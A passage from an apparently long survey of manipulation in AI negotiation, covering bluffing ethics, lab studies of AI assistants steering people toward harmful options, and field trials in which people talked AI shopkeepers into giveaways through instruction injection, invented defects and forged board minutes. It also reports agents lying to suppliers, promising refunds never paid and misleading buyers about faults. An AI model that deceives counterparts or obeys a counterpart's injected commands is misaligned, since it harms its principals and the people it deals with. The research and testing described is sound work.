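| Refusing to reveal one's limit | No | No | No | Not manipulation |
| Claiming a false limit | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, if believed |
| A true plea of poverty | No | If it stirs undue pity | Possibly | Usually not manipulation |
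| A false plea of poverty | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Manipulation, if believed |
| Inventing a defect in the car | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, if believed |
| Text meant to be read as a command | Yes | Disputed | No | Manipulation, if obeyed |

An anchor is an early number that pulls later offers towards it. If an opening price of $40,000 for a car raises the buyer's estimate of its value without the buyer noticing, the price is a hidden influence. Whether it is also trickery depends on the seller's aim, since a seller may open high only to leave room for concessions. The working definition depends on the number's effect. A buyer who matches concessions dollar for dollar will overpay after a high opening, and a seller who counts on this is exploiting a flaw. But if the buyer simply refuses a bad offer, the seller has not manipulated them.

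On all three accounts, a negotiator may keep their limit private. Each side knows the other has a limit and doesn't expect to be told what it is.

A buyer who truthfully says that $15,000 is all they have gives the seller a relevant reason to lower the price, because asking for more can't produce a sale. The statement may also arouse pity. A private seller can reasonably concede out of pity, but an agent selling for a firm would be giving away its principal's money, so pity is a good reason for it to concede only if the principal would want it to. If the buyer keeps bringing up their hardship after the seller has refused, the plea can also become a form of pressure.

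A false plea of poverty can read exactly like a true one, so researchers need to know a buyer's actual budget before they can say whether the plea was manipulative.

Inventing a defect, such as worn brakes, is the clearest case of trickery in the table. It can do more damage than a false limit because it may lead the seller to underestimate what anyone would pay for the car, including other buyers.

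The last case, instruction injection, is peculiar to machines. A buyer might type a line ordering the seller's agent to accept $5,000 and end the talks. A human seller would dismiss this, but an LLM agent receives both its principal's instructions and the buyer's messages as text, and it may obey the wrong one. This comes closer to bypassing reason than almost anything people do to each other in a negotiation. The trickery account applies if the agent wrongly concludes that the order came from its principal, assuming such a system can have beliefs. It applies less easily if the text simply triggers obedience. The working definition covers the case either way, because a flaw in the agent's processing is enough.

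### Is a bluff wrong when everyone expects it?

People are more tolerant of false limits than of invented defects. The best-known defence of bluffing comes from Albert Carr (1968), in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, an essay in the Harvard Business Review. Carr compared business to poker and wrote that its ethics are "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion." Applied to negotiation, the argument has four steps:

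1. Business is like a game, with its own rules.
2. The rules allow bluffing, and everyone involved knows this.
3. People who take part accept the rules.
4. A bluff that stays within the rules therefore wrongs nobody.

Carr also thought that business people who refuse to use such tactics put themselves at a serious disadvantage.

Critics have attacked each of the first three steps. *Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr conflates poker with games in general, although only some games involve bluffing. It also discusses Norman Gillespie's objection that business is one part of a wider ethical life. If so, the fact that business people commonly bluff doesn't settle whether they should.

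In *The Morality of Bluffing*, Carson (2005) denies that everyone in business negotiations endorses false statements about their limits. Someone buying a first car may not know that sellers make such statements. Carson's earlier work defended a narrower rule, under which misstating one's position is usually permissible if one has good reason to think the other party is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise.

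The third step infers that people who know about a practice accept it. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, agrees with the critics that consent can't justify these lies, but offers a different justification. A football player who knowingly joins a game takes on the risk of being tackled, even if they announce that they don't consent to it. Strudler argues that people who knowingly and voluntarily enter a negotiation similarly take on the risk of being lied to about the other side's limit, as long as it is fair to expose them to that risk.

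Strudler was responding to Charles Sherwood, who holds that lying in business is no less wrong than lying elsewhere. Sherwood replies that most people don't choose this risk, because they need a car or a home and can't get one without negotiating. He also doubts that lies about limits can be kept separate from other lies. "I won't pay more than $16,000" easily becomes "I only have $16,000", which is a claim about the buyer's bank account.

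They also disagree about what such statements could still communicate if everyone accepted that they might be false. Sherwood thinks they would become almost meaningless, while Strudler thinks they can still carry information indirectly. Suppose every buyer understates their limit by $2,000. A seller who hears $16,000 correctly infers $18,000, and the bluff deceives nobody. This convention protects experienced bluffers but disadvantages an honest buyer whose limit really is $16,000. That buyer has no simple way to say so, and the seller may hold out for a price the buyer can't pay.

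Negotiators probably don't have to bluff. A buyer can keep a limit secret without lying by making a policy of never discussing it.

### The rule for lawyers

American legal ethics rules make a distinction similar to the one many negotiators make. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1(a), quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to third persons. But according to the official comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, accepted conventions mean that people ordinarily don't take certain statements in a negotiation as statements of material fact, including estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement. Under the same comment, lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, although a failure to act can sometimes amount to misrepresentation.

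A lawyer may therefore be allowed to say that a client won't accept less than $50,000 when the client would take $40,000. The association's ethics committee applied the rule to negotiation in a 2006 opinion. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes a later discussion of the same distinction, with the example of a lawyer who misstates a cost that is actually $20 per employee. The rule forbids that because it is a false statement of material fact.

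Claims about rival offers are harder to classify. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* opens its report on the 2006 opinion with a car owner who says another buyer has already offered more, and calls such posturing an expected part of haggling. But if a lawyer invented that offer, the claim would look more like a false statement of fact than a statement about what the client would accept.

The rule classifies statements by subject, whereas the working definition classifies them by how they influence the listener. A false claim about one's limit is therefore manipulation if the other side believes it, even where the rule permits the claim. The rule also depends on a shared convention, as Carr's argument does.

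### When one party doesn't apply the convention

An LLM agent can probably describe the convention, since its training text contains plenty of haggling. But it may fail to use information it has, like the informed agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested. If a buyer with a limit of $18,000 claims a limit of $16,000, a selling agent that treats the claim as true may accept $16,000 and cost its principal up to $2,000.

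Carr's second step fails here because one party is not playing by the supposed rules. The principal may know them, but since the principal bears the loss, it matters more whether the principal took on the risk. A firm that tested its agent against bluffs and chose to use it anyway arguably did, while a customer who let a shopping app negotiate without knowing how it treats such claims probably did not.

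Even a principal who knew the risk might have a complaint under Strudler's fairness condition, by which it can be unfair to lie about a limit to a naive negotiator. If a buyer has discovered that an agent believes every stated limit, the buyer is in much the same position as a salesperson with a gullible customer. Carson's rule is stricter. A buyer who knows that a firm has forbidden its agent to lie has no reason to think that the agent is bluffing too.

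The defence therefore holds only if the agent can discount such claims, or if its principal knowingly and fairly accepted the risk that it can't. In an experiment, the agent's loss is the same whether or not the buyer did anything wrong.

The convention is also uncertain when the AI bluffs to a person. Many people expect a human car dealer to exaggerate but may not expect it of software, especially software that presents itself as an assistant.

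### How AI systems manipulate people

An AI agent may also mislead people without anyone telling it to. An early example comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). The researchers, most of them at Facebook, collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for each kind of item, and the whole set was worth 10 points to each.

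The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the conversations. They then rewarded one copy for the points it earned in practice negotiations against another copy that stayed fixed. The agent also planned ahead by simulating how a conversation might end after each of ten possible messages and choosing the one with the best expected score. Nobody programmed the agent to deceive, and the people in the training data were generally honest, but it could still choose a misleading message if that led to more points.

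Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which agents showed interest in worthless items and later gave them up as if making a concession. In one negotiation, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

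This example is less clear than described. The agent never said it valued the books, and asking for nearly everything is an ordinary opening demand. The only false statement came from the person, who said the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points. A better test would check whether agents ask for items that are worthless to them more often when giving those items up later is likely to win a concession.

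The harder bargaining also led to fewer deals. Against people who believed they were talking to another person, the agent with both reward training and planning averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, counting an impasse as zero. The version that only imitated people averaged 4.7 to their 5.8. The trained agent outscored its counterparts but earned no more than the imitator, because it reached a deal only 57% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the imitator.

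### A randomised experiment with 233 people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate manipulation in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three assistants, all built on GPT-4o. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

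Each person considered three hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. People rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The manipulative assistants earned 100 points for steering someone to the targeted harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.

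| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option, financial | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the difference is large either way. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, only 13% of people with the manipulative assistant, and 29% of those whose assistant also had the list, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about one.

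Sabour and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a list of tactics added little, so it didn't need the list to cause harm. But they go too far in concluding that a hidden goal is enough, because both manipulative assistants also had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy.

The study also provides little evidence about how people would fare in a negotiation. The participants thought the assistant was on their side, while a buyer knows that a seller wants a higher price. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' terms, these assistants were manipulators, not contenders. The participants also had none of their own money at stake, so they may have scrutinized the advice less than they would in real life. Researchers could test the effect of believing that the assistant is on one's side by telling some participants that it earns a commission.

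### Manipulation that varies by task

A model that misleads people in one setting may not do so in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios by June 2026 with six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The six tasks were bargaining, debate, sharing a common fund, selling a product, choosing a candidate in a committee, and sorting email. For each task, they varied whether the prompt prohibited or permitted manipulation, what the model could gain or lose, and how useful manipulation would be.

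In the bargaining task, two copies of a model discussed how to divide 100 tokens, and then each stated how much it valued them. A formula divided the tokens in proportion to the stated values. If both said 50, each got 50 tokens, but an agent that said 150 when the other said 50 got 75. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the agent's true value by more than 10%. They set the penalty for misstatement at 0, 80 or 250, and at 250 misstatement was a losing strategy.

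Claude Opus 4.7 lied in 11.9% of cases, the lowest rate among the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Llama 3.3 70B, the only non-reasoning model tested, lied in 9.5%. At the highest penalty, the reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama's rate barely changed. Llama's low overall rate is therefore a poor indicator of how it responds to penalties.

These lies don't fit the working definition neatly. The formula rewarded an overstatement even if the other agent didn't believe it, so a liar could win without influencing anyone's judgment. Zaman and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. Read literally, it might even include a seller's silence about their lowest price.

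The selling task is closer to the case of the invented defect. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the model selling it had a list of its known faults. Product quality affected the rate of false and misleading answers more than three times as strongly as prompt wording did. The models were more likely to mislead when the truth would lose the sale.

The researchers then ranked the models in each task by how much they manipulated when the prompt allowed it, and calculated the correlation between rankings for each pair of the first five tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

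With only six models, any one of these correlations could be far from its true value. The low average correlation may also partly reflect differences in what the tasks measured. The debate score was how far a model moved the jurors' beliefs after the researchers assigned it the false side, which depends heavily on persuasive skill, while the bargaining score was how often the model made a false statement. The low average is still a good reason not to assume that a model that bargains honestly over tokens will be honest about a car's brakes.

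## How people have talked AI negotiators into bad deals

In 2023, visitors to a public event on digital technology in central Europe could try to buy a used car from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) analysed 41 of these negotiations in *Negotiating with LLMs*. The model is several generations behind those of December 2026, so the prices people got are now mainly of historical interest, but how they got them is still a useful guide to what might go wrong with later models.

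### The used-car experiment

Participants knew that the seller was an AI. The researchers told them that comparable cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, that they should pay as little as possible, and that they could bargain however they liked. The seller always opened at $45,000, and then both sides typed freely. Negotiations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and in about a quarter of them two people bargained together.

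About 60% of the talks ended in a deal. In another 20% the participant stopped negotiating, and in the rest one side suggested giving up and the other agreed. The mean price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about 10% got below $10,000. The price figures seem to include the last price offered in talks that failed, because the statistical analysis of prices covers all 41 negotiations.

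The seller usually made small concessions and often proposed the midpoint between the two sides' positions. This worked against people who gave up early. In one negotiation it held at $40,000 against offers of $19,000 and $20,000, and participants commonly left after two or more such refusals. But it was inconsistent, and once asked for $43,500 right after the buyer had turned down $42,000.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who wrote shorter messages got better prices, but this is inconsistent with how they interpret their own regression. They take the negative coefficient for closing a deal as a link with lower prices. The coefficient for message length is also negative, so by the same interpretation, longer messages went with lower prices. Neither conclusion is secure, because the regression has seven predictors and only 41 negotiations.

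### Four weaknesses

The tactics that worked exploited four weaknesses in the AI seller. It accepted false claims that it had made an error, believed in defects the buyer invented, and conceded again when the buyer repeated a complaint. Those three were failures of reasoning. The fourth was that it treated the buyer's text as instructions because it didn't recognise who may give it orders.

**Accepting claims of error.** One participant wanted to pay between $15,000 and $20,000. The AI seller proposed $20,000, calling it the middle of that range, then apologised and dropped to $17,500 when the participant objected. The participant's arithmetic was right, although Schneider and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate false claims of error. The seller's mistake was to assume that the middle of the buyer's budget was a suitable price. In a clearer example, the researchers themselves told the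 seller, after it had agreed to sell for $37,000, that the money was supposed to go to the buyer. The seller accepted this and promised to pay it.

**Believing invented defects.** A buyer talked the AI seller down to $9,000 by complaining of rust, missing winter tyres and torn seats. The seller could not check these claims because its prompt contained no facts about the car. It described a 2018 BMW to one buyer and an Audi to another, and its assurances that the car was in good condition were also invented. A seller with a real car could inspect it or consult its service record.

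**Conceding to repetition.** A buyer in the pre-test complained that the car had no airbag, and the AI seller offered the car for $3,000. When the buyer sent the identical message again, the seller cut the price to $2,000. It then suggested a sum in Vietnamese currency worth about $21, because the buyer had earlier claimed to want the car for a holiday in Vietnam. The buyer then talked the seller into deducting $400 for the tyres, which left the seller owing the buyer $379.

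Repetition did not always work. The researchers got $5,000 off by objecting that the seller hadn't mentioned the year of manufacture when justifying its price, but when they repeated the demand, the price stayed at $32,000. In another negotiation, the buyer typed only numbers. The seller came down from $45,000 to $30,000 in three equal steps, even though the buyer's last offer was $5,000 lower than the one before.

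An AI seller can be talked into a bad deal if it treats the buyer's messages as instructions. One participant told the seller to disregard its instructions and play a different character, in a story where only giving the car away could prevent a catastrophe. The seller gave the car away. Another participant's simpler attempt backfired because the seller took it as a request to stop playing and ended the negotiation.

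All four weaknesses allow manipulation under the working definition, though they harm the principal differently. A seller that wrongly believes the car is rusty is still trying to get the highest price it can. But if it takes on the buyer's story, it has stopped working for its principal, and better information about the car would not help.

Some tactics failed. The seller refused to give in to a threat of violence and turned down an absurd barter. It also gave buyers help they didn't use. When one participant asked how to keep the price to $22,000, the seller suggested giving up the warranty and the extras.

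### Problems with the design

The seller in this experiment had no minimum price. Its prompt told it to maximise the price and "negotiate hard", but also to agree on a fair price with the buyer, so a seller that accepted $15,000 might have been following its instructions. Other deals are harder to excuse, such as one in which the seller asked for $40,000 and then accepted $4,400 in instalments, when the lowest price mentioned in its prompt was $10,000. Paying the buyer is worse than no deal under any reading of the prompt. The researchers had tried a $30,000 minimum in early tests, and keeping it in the experiment would have let them measure how much each tactic cost the seller.

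The prompt also made it hard to tell who could give orders. Its writer proposed a game and said they wanted to buy the car, and the buyer's messages followed in the same chat. As far as the model could tell, the same user had set the rules and was bargaining over the car, and that user might reasonably change the game. Obeying a buyer is more clearly an error when a firm has given the agent its instructions separately.

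Nobody stood to gain or lose any money, and passers-by could watch the screens, which may have encouraged people to show off. There were also no human sellers for comparison. The experiment shows that ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo had these weaknesses and that members of the public could find some of them within minutes. Several of the most extreme results came from the researchers or the pre-test, so the experiment doesn't show how often each tactic works. It also doesn't show how much a firm with a properly instructed agent would have lost.

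### An AI shopkeeper with real customers

Anthropic's employees had more to gain when the company put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in early 2025. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments, and was restocked by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was told that it owned the shop, that it should make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

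Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many people then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

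The shop lost money, but persuasion was only part of the cause. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius bought and sold for less than it had paid. Claudius quoted prices for them without doing any research, so customers could get a bargain without tricking it. It also failed to accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Claudius refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. Its safety training evidently protected it against some kinds of pressure, but not against ordinary pleas for a lower price. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

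Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. It also had a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

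The shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunding one $10 item loses as much revenue as discounting four of them by 25%. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots, and it gives more of the credit to the compulsory checks.

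The fall in discounts is also weaker evidence than it appears that the AI had become a tougher negotiator. The company changed the model, tools and prompts during the same period, and by then its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

Some employees had moved on to claims about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new boss, one employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. It then seemed to confuse naming the boss with choosing one, and announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to restore Seymour Cash as chief executive.

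### Two newsrooms

In November 2025, Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who wrote about the trial, reports that the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules when only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another journalist accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. After someone suggested that a PlayStation 5 would be good marketing, Claudius approved the purchase. It also approved buying wine and a live fish, and it gave all of these items away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

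The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, at first refused to cut prices or take special orders. The reporter who had spent 140 messages on the first version then produced a forged company charter, which made the staff's enjoyment part of the business's purpose, and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

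The newer agents resisted simple requests for a lower price better but still fell for false evidence about who could give them orders. The reporter exploited two of the weaknesses seen in the car sale. The agents reasoned badly about whether the papers were genuine, so they put a customer's wishes above their principal's. The buyer in the car sale had needed only a command and a story, but the reporter had to supply documents that a careless human employee might also have believed.

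The Wall Street Journal also reports another possible cause, suggested by Anthropic and Andon Labs. The agent might have lost track of its goals because too much conversation had built up in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Showing the same forged papers to a fresh copy of the agent would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public. The journalists were also trying to make the agent fail, and would have a story if they succeeded, so their results don't show how often ordinary customers would succeed.

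In 2026, journalists at Fortune tried to fool a similar agent with a forged letter. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One of them used Claude to write a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it.

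Vendo's refusal may not show progress since the boardroom coup, because the agent may not have detected that the letter was forged. Vendo had already refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and the head of Andon Labs responded to the news about the letter by talking about illegal goods. If the letter asked for such goods, Vendo could have refused because of them. Claudius had also refused sensitive orders in early 2025, while it was handing out discounts. A forged letter asking for something harmless, such as a lower price, would be a better test. Vendo's main failures came from overload. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before the conference.

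### Shops outside the laboratory

In early 2026, a shop owner in Britain said that a customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to give a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order for more than £8,000. The owner said that honouring the order would mean losing thousands of pounds on materials alone, but the customer refused to let the owner cancel it and threatened to sue. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* bases the story on the owner's unverified Reddit post and doesn't name the model. If the story is true, an agent was still giving in to a persistent customer more than two years after the car experiment, this time with real money at stake.

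Losses alone are poor evidence that customers have outwitted an AI seller. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona handles everything except making and serving the coffee. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has ordered 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

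Mona's deals with customers look more reasonable than its orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a customer who paid $952, or about $3.17 a cup, for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, which probably cost the café very little.

A profit can also mislead, because an agent may earn it by cheating. AP reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, a Claude agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal, which an owner who looked only at the balance would have seen as an improvement.

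### Paid experiments with newer models

Unlike field trials, experiments can isolate the effect of a tactic. Several experiments from 2026 used current models or paid people according to how well they bargained.

Cash prizes were enough to make some entrants in a prompt-writing competition try instruction injection. Vaccaro and colleagues held the competition, in which the entrants' agents met in more than 180,000 negotiations, and Vaccaro and Curhan list injection among its AI-specific strategies. However, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is a poor guide to newer models.

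*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in a laboratory at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Of the 78 people recruited, two thirds bargained with the AI and the rest with each other. Each person played ten rounds and received 500 yen plus 40 yen for every point earned in one randomly chosen round.

In each round, two players divided 100 points through up to three alternating offers. The first player's discount factor was 0.6 and the second player's was 0.4. If the third offer failed, both got nothing.

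Reasoning backwards gives the smallest opening offer that a player who cared only about points would accept. In the third stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. To avoid a third stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first player needs to offer only 16 points at the start.

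When GPT-5.4 went first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. This was far more than the theoretical minimum, but people made similar opening offers, averaging about 38 points to the AI and 42 to each other. People also had nothing to gain by refusing 40 points, because even getting all 100 points in the second stage would have earned them only 40.

The totals that Fu and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.4 refused about 15% of people's opening offers, although nearly all of those offers were above 16 points. In this game, it neither accepted every offer nor strictly maximised its score. But the players exchanged only numbers, so people couldn't invent a defect, claim that the AI had made an error or pose as its boss. The result is therefore evidence about the model's generosity, but it is little evidence of whether the weaknesses found in 2023 persist.

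People seem to start from a harder position when they think they are facing an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. Their first offers averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. An agent that habitually splits the difference would end up with a worse deal after a low first offer, even though such an offer isn't manipulation.

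Some evidence also suggests that GPT-5.4 bargains softly when the other side pleads. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it played a buyer against an AI seller that begged for a quick deal, and scored 0.38 where a smaller model trained to bargain scored 0.70. A desperate seller should be easy to bargain down. However, the low score could reflect a general reluctance to press for a better price, and the seller was not a person.

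Chen and Huang (2026), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, ran an experiment closer to commercial bargaining. People acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with suppliers run by language models. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Perhaps open conversation helped the retailers win back some of that advantage, but the structured-offer condition did not expose the suppliers to the tactics people used to empty the vending machine.

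## Measuring how far a negotiator can be exploited

Customers can exploit an AI shopkeeper by talking it into giving away its stock, but such episodes don't show whether one agent is more vulnerable than another. To compare agents, researchers need to measure how much each one loses, relative to a baseline, against a counterpart who targets its weaknesses. Game theorists call this loss exploitability.

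### Exploitability in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. When there are two players, the value of the game to a player is the highest average payoff that player can guarantee against any opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy s as

exploitability(s) = v − u(s, b),

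where v is the value of the game and u(s, b) is the average payoff of s against b, the opponent's best response to it.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. The value of the game is zero, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. If a player instead picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 25 cents. The exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is therefore 25 cents a round.

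Johanson and colleagues studied two-player poker and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. One program, A60, lost nearly three times as much, 2,170, to a strategy designed to beat it. But a program that played close to the equilibrium strategy, without trying to exploit anyone, won only 93 from A60.

The main objection to exploitability as a measure of skill, made by Davis (2015), is that it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is and often correlates poorly with results against a range of opponents. Davis proposed testing strategies against "pretty-good responses", opponents that adapt to a strategy's weaknesses but have limited power to exploit them. Ordinary customers and suppliers are probably closer to these than to a perfect opponent.

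### Why bargaining needs another baseline

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but each player gets the same payoff in all of them, so losses can be measured from a single value. Bargaining has no such value. Suppose the buyer and seller of the car each write down a price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller is going to write $19,000, the buyer can do no better than to write $19,000 too, and vice versa. The same is true of $15,000 and every other price in the bargaining range, so the buyer's gain in equilibrium could be anything from nothing to $6,000. Rubinstein's model gives a single price, but only by fixing the order of the offers and assuming that both sides know each other's limits and patience.

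Bargaining also isn't zero-sum, so the opponent who gains the most for itself is not the one who does the most harm. A seller who only wanted to hurt the buyer could refuse every offer. Even a skilful buyer would then gain nothing, so worst-case results would not distinguish good negotiators from bad ones.

A seller who wants a profit is a more useful opponent. When the buyer is a simple program, researchers can work out what such a seller should do. For example, if the buyer follows a fixed concession schedule, the seller should wait for the deadline. Nobody can do this calculation for an LLM agent in open conversation, because the seller can type anything. Tests can show that an agent loses at least a certain amount, but they can't rule out larger losses.

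Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues take a more game-theoretic approach in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They treat the choice of negotiator as a move in a larger game, with options that include nine LLM variants and a rigid strategy called "Tough". They find the equilibria of that game and calculate each negotiator's regret, which is how much less it earns than the best available choice when everyone else plays the equilibrium. This gives bargaining a well-defined baseline, but the baseline depends on which negotiators are in the pool. If none of them invents a defect in the goods, an agent's regret can't reflect how it would respond to one that did.

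### A practical measure

A simpler baseline is the agent's own result when nobody is trying to manipulate it:

loss to manipulation = average gain against a neutral counterpart − average gain against a manipulative one.

Both counterparts must have the same goods, facts and limits, and differ only in that one adds pressure or falsehoods. An impasse counts as a gain of zero. Schneider and colleagues let all their participants bargain as they liked, so their car experiment has no neutral condition for comparison.

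Suppose an AI buyer will pay at most $20,000 for a car and buys it for $16,500 from a neutral seller whose minimum is $14,000. Another seller, with an identical car and the same minimum, pleads that a lower price would mean missing the rent, and the buyer pays $18,000. The buyer's gain falls from $3,500 to $2,000. This $1,500 loss is 25% of the surplus, which is the $6,000 between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum. Dividing by the surplus makes it possible to compare losses in a car sale with losses in a supply contract.

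The measure has a serious flaw when used alone. A buyer might offer $16,000, never move, and reach a deal half the time whatever the seller says. It would gain $4,000 on each deal, or $2,000 on average across all its negotiations.

| Buyer | Average gain, neutral seller | Average gain, pleading seller | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Rigid | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

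The rigid buyer scores as perfectly resistant to manipulation, but it earns its principal no more than the flexible buyer does under pressure, and $1,500 less without pressure. Evaluations therefore need to report the resistance score alongside the deal rate and the gain against a neutral counterpart.

### Responding to the truth

Even a high deal rate doesn't show that an agent can tell a relevant fact from a false claim. Suppose the seller has a written offer of $17,000 from someone else and so won't accept less. A buyer who believes this can pay $17,500 and still gain $2,500, but one who dismisses it and stays at $16,500 loses the car.

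Researchers can test whether an agent can be exploited with forged evidence by presenting it with a genuine letter and a forged one. The agent needs a way to check them, such as a phone number. A skilled agent concedes only to the genuine letter.

If the agent cannot check, the best policy depends on how common forgeries are. In this example, believing a genuine letter gains the buyer $2,500. Believing a forged one costs $1,000, because the buyer pays $17,500 when $16,500 would have been enough. The buyer should therefore believe such letters if more than about 29% of them are genuine. An agent that followed this rule would lose money to forgers and still earn more on average than one that believed nobody, so minimizing losses to manipulation is not always the right goal.

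In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measure an agent's honesty and its credulity, meaning how far it trusts what its counterpart tells it, and compare its deals with game-theoretic solutions. They test cases where both agents know all the facts, only one does, or neither does. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misleads its counterpart about what a "fair price" would be. The comparison with the best available deal matters because a test of credulity alone would favour a buyer who believed nothing.

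### Making the comparison fair

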